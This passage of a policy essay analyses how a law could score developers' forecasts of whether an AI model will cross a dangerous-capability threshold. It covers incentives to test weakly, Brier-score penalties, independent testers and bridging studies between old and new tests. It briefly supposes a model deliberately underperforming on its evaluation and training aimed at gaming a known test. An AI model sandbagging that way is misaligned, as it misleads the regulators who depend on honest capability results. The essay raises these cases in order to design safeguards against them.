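| 50 tasks, weak elicitation that loses 8 points | 10% | €1.0 million |

A developer can get from the first row to the last without cheating, just because a manager decides that another month of work on prompts isn't worth the engineers' time.

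A developer could also avoid ever being fined under the same law by forecasting a 95% chance of crossing the threshold for every model. The regulator would then learn nothing about which models need attention.

How tempting this is depends on what a high forecast costs. If it obliges the developer to tighten security before training, the developer will compare that cost, c, with the fine it risks by giving a low forecast. Let p be the chance that the model crosses, d the chance that the test then shows it, and F the fine. A low forecast is cheaper when

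$$c > p\,d\,F$$

With p at 20%, full testing effort and a €10 million fine, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.45 × 10, or €0.9 million. With weak elicitation it is only €0.2 million. Weak testing therefore both hides crossings and lowers the expected fine for forecasting that there won't be one. If early preparation costs almost nothing, the developer instead has an incentive to forecast a crossing every time.

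### Remedies and what they cost

A law could penalize forecasts that are too high or too low by charging developers €10 million times their Brier score. If the real chance of a crossing is 20%, a developer that says so pays €1.6 million on average, one that says 95% pays €7.2 million, and one that says zero pays €2.0 million. If saying zero saves a developer €0.9 million in preparation, it will still say zero, because its average penalty rises by only €0.4 million. To prevent this, the multiplier would have to exceed €22.5 million, and even an honest developer would then pay more than €3.6 million on average. A fixed payment to everyone who files a forecast could offset that charge without changing which forecast is most profitable.

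Two-sided penalties would also punish a developer for its caution if it forecast a 90% chance of crossing the threshold, then saw worrying early results and stopped training. The forecast should therefore apply only if the developer completes the training run it described.

None of these penalties works if the developer can decide how thoroughly to test its model, so someone else has to run the tests, or at least repeat them. The EU Code already requires independent outside evaluators for most new models, and after release they should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. California has also adopted laws that set standards for independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices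 while government bodies verify their claims.

Outside testing takes time, and it gives more people access to a model without its safeguards. Because qualified testers are scarce, the Code lets a company go ahead without one if an early search fails, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. Testers who rely on a developer for access may hesitate to offend it. They would be less dependent on the developer if a regulator chose them and paid them with public money or a levy on developers.

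**Protected disclosure.** A developer that discovers a crossing months after release has found evidence against its own forecast. If the law punishes the developer based on that evidence, it will stop looking. A law could instead promise not to treat a promptly reported discovery as proof that the forecast was dishonest or careless. The Code has a similar protection for accidents, stating that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". California has a confidential channel through which large developers submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

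If reports are confidential, though, outsiders can't check anything. A developer might also claim to have just discovered something it had known all along, so the promise should cover the new finding and not any older documents. Employees could expose this, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection, and a developer may well use contractors to run its tests.

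### What to fix before training

Most arguments about whether a forecast missed would be shorter if the developer had settled a few terms when it made the forecast. The invented developer originally gave "a 20% chance of reaching a 50% success rate on a certain kind of task". Here is what it would have had to add:

| Term | Left open at first | Version that someone could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Which tasks, and how many | 1,200 tasks that an outside tester writes and keeps private |
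| Tools and budget | Scaffold, web access, computing budget | One named scaffold, no web access, 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts | One or ten | One per task |
| Decision rule | What to do with a close score | Crossed at 629 passes or more, not crossed at 571 or fewer; in between, mark the forecast against the probability of a crossing |
| Date of judgment | Any time after training | 60 days after training ends |
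| Later gains | Whether better tools count | They don't count here; a separate forecast covers the best public method a year after release |
| Disputes | Who decides | Three people, named before training |

The decision rule uses the 95% guard bands for 1,200 tasks. The budget could be a lone misuser's or a well-funded group's, as long as the forecaster specifies which.

Suppose the model passes 552 of the 1,200 tasks, which is again 46%. It has not crossed the threshold, so the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04. With only the original 50 tasks, the verdict would have been undetermined.

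Eight months after release, outside programmers write the better scaffold that raises the model's score to 62%. Under the original wording, critics could say the developer's forecast was wrong, and the developer could reply that nobody had mentioned future tools. Under the new terms, the result counts toward the second forecast. If the developer gave that forecast a 35% probability, and the 62% holds up on the private tasks at the one-year mark, the second forecast scores 0.42. The first forecast's score stays at 0.04. The developer has to deal with the more capable model whatever the scores are.

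The panel should reopen the first verdict if the test proves defective, but not because better methods have appeared. If someone shows a year later that answers had leaked, or that the model had deliberately underperformed, then the 552 passes were never a fair measure under the agreed terms. The panel would need the power to correct the result, and a deadline after which the result is final.

The more exactly these terms describe a test, the further the forecast moves from what people care about. The public wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but the developer has forecast a score on one set of tasks with one scaffold. A regulator should use the result to check the developer's forecasting, and use wider evidence to judge the danger.

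### When the test goes out of date

One objection to choosing the test before training is that AI changes too quickly. By the time training ends, the test may be too easy to measure the model's capability, or its tasks may depend on software that has changed. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to do well or badly on it. Keeping the tasks private makes this harder, but the developer can still train the model on similar ones.

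The forecast can deal with this by naming a successor test, or a body that will choose one, and requiring a bridging study. In such a study, the tester runs the same older models on both tests and works out which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold. Suppose five older models get these results:

| Older model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% |
| B | 30% | 19% |
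| C | 40% | 31% |
| D | 50% | 38% |
| E | 60% | 50% |

The straight line that fits these points best is

$$\text{new} = 0.95 \times \text{old} - 8$$

so the old threshold of 50% becomes 39.5%. The points don't lie exactly on the line, and there are only five. Allowing for both, a model at exactly 50% on the old test would score between about 34% and 45% on the new one, with 95% confidence. The tester could call anything below that range not crossed and anything above it crossed. The range is much wider than the guard band on the old test, which is the cost of changing tests midway.

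The threshold has to lie within the range of the older models' scores, as it does here. Extending the line beyond those scores would assume that it stays straight where nobody has checked. The tester should also finish the bridging study before seeing the new model's results, since small choices about which older models to include could move the converted threshold.

A bridge can also help expose training for the test. A model that scores 60% on the old test should score about 49% on the new one. If it scores only 30%, it may have practised on tasks like the old ones without gaining the wider skill.

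Sometimes the older models' results on the old and new tasks won't be consistent, as happened when METR changed its tasks in January 2026. The developer should therefore state in the forecast how wide a range would be too wide to score. If the range is wider than that, the panel would leave the forecast unscored, but the regulator could still examine whether the developer had made it honestly and carefully.
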